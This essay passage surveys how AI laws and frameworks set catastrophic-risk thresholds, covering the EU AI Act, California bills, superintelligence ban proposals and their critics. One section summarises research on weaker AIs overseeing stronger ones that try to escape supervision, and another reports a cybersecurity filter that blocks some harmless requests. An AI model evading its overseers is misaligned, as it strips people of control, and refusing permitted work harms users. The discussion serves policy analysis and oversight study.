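Koessler and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. This initial measure is easy to check, but they consider computing power a very imperfect guide to danger, useful mainly for deciding which models need a closer look.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign it must define levels of each serious risk by what a model can do, and they may add estimates of probability. They must also leave a safety margin for mistakes in testing. They may continue development or release only if they judge the risk acceptable, so the developer largely decides when the code requires a stop.

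California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 makes large developers publish the thresholds they use but lets them choose those thresholds. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of a large model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting partly that it would apply strict standards even to basic uses of large models.

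The Californian Act counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. At $10 million a life, 50 deaths come to $500 million and the deaths of everyone alive to $80 quadrillion. If a false alarm costs the same in both cases, K is 160 million times larger for extinction. A law that sets one probability threshold for "catastrophic risk" will therefore be far too strict for the smaller disasters or far too lax for the largest.

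One company may also work with two definitions of catastrophic risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with the Californian and European rules, but it still bases its decisions on a separate framework of its own. The document notes that that framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law (OpenAI, 2026).

### The Compton constant

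In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three co-authors proposed in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a highly advanced AI. The name refers to the risk limit that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb test.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often a weaker AI could keep a stronger one under control. It treats oversight as a game between the two and gives each player an Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess. Models of different abilities were tested in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. The paper then considers a chain of overseers, in which each AI supervises a slightly stronger one. When the final system was 400 Elo points ahead of the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player would score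 about 91%, the best chain succeeded 52% of the time in the debate game but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three.

If those failure rates were the chance of a catastrophe, a developer would not need extreme stakes to justify a halt. Halting would be better if K is above about 1.1 at a 48% chance of failure, or above about 0.1 at 91%. But losing one of these games is very different from losing control of the world. The calculation also holds only if the stronger AI is trying to escape supervision and if results from small games still apply to systems much more capable than those tested.

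A Compton constant would be most informative if it were high, as it is here. A figure of one in a million would be much less informative, because the calculation itself might be flawed. The constant also supplies only p, so somebody would still have to decide how high p could be before development had to stop.

### Calls for a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that could outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public support for building such AI and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

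The statement gives no probability of disaster. It mentions dangers ranging from lost jobs and freedoms to human extinction, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Its case therefore rests mainly on how much is at stake while the danger remains unresolved. Evidence could in principle meet that burden, but a consensus might require agreement on K as well as p. Two scientists who both put the danger at 1% could still disagree about whether that is safe. The statement also demands public support, which no test of a model could establish.

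Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by contrast, base their argument on their near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. At a probability of 95%, halting has the lower expected loss as long as a false alarm is less than 19 times as bad as a miss, so their argument does not depend on an extreme K.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The limit is very low because nobody knows how much computing power it would take to build a superintelligence. This part of the plan resembles the standard of being unable to rule out danger.

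In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in Reason magazine.

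A ban of this kind depends on what a system is or can do, so legislators can support it without agreeing on a probability of extinction. One might vote for it because they accept the 5% or 10% estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and another because they think even a tiny chance of extinction is too high.

### Do these rules protect people from the wrong dangers?

Some critics think that talk of extinction takes attention away from harm that AI already does. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, pointed to problems such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people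 more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about public concern, but weaker evidence about legislators and safety teams, who have limited time and money and may have to choose which harms to address.

Writing in 2025 for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Khlaaf and Myers West say they think appeals to extreme stakes have weakened safety rules. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations use the fear of extinction and of an arms race with China to justify rushing AI into military systems. They think many of those AI systems would fail the safety standards that engineers have applied since the early nuclear age.

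In terms of K, Khlaaf and Myers West object that fear of a hostile country's dominance adds a catastrophe to the harms of halting, and so raises the danger threshold. They call the claims about an arms race unsubstantiated. They are right that such claims need evidence, as does any other claim that a halt would backfire. But extreme stakes do not in themselves favour weak standards, because they can also support stricter rules when the catastrophe would come from going ahead.

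Applying the old standards unchanged would also keep today's AI models out of many critical systems, because nobody can show by testing alone that complex software fails less than once in a billion hours. Khlaaf and Myers West accept this exclusion for weapons and critical infrastructure, but a limit that strict would be harder to defend for a chatbot that helps people write letters.

They also object to who decides which risks are acceptable. Starr believed that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and leave elected representatives and regulators to judge which are acceptable. Richard Jeffrey divided the labour in much the same way. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's leaders currently do both the estimating and the judging for their own models. Koessler and her colleagues, who are more sympathetic to company frameworks, agree that regulators are the most legitimate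 people to set the limits.

Other critics worry that rules based on catastrophe will block useful systems. This already happens on a small scale. Anthropic says the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of Mythos 5.1, will stop some harmless requests because it chose a wide safety margin. A blocked user loses some time or has to use another model, which is a minor harm if the filter prevents even a few serious attacks.

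An unnecessary ban can do much more harm. The Reason article argues that the Sanders and Casar bill would make AI systems already in use illegal. If the bill's list of precursor traits is that broad, a false alarm would take away benefits people already have, as well as those they might get from superintelligence. That would lower K, so it would take a higher probability of danger to justify the bill. Casar has since called for a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, which would give up fewer benefits. He wants it to be a priority for the next Congress.
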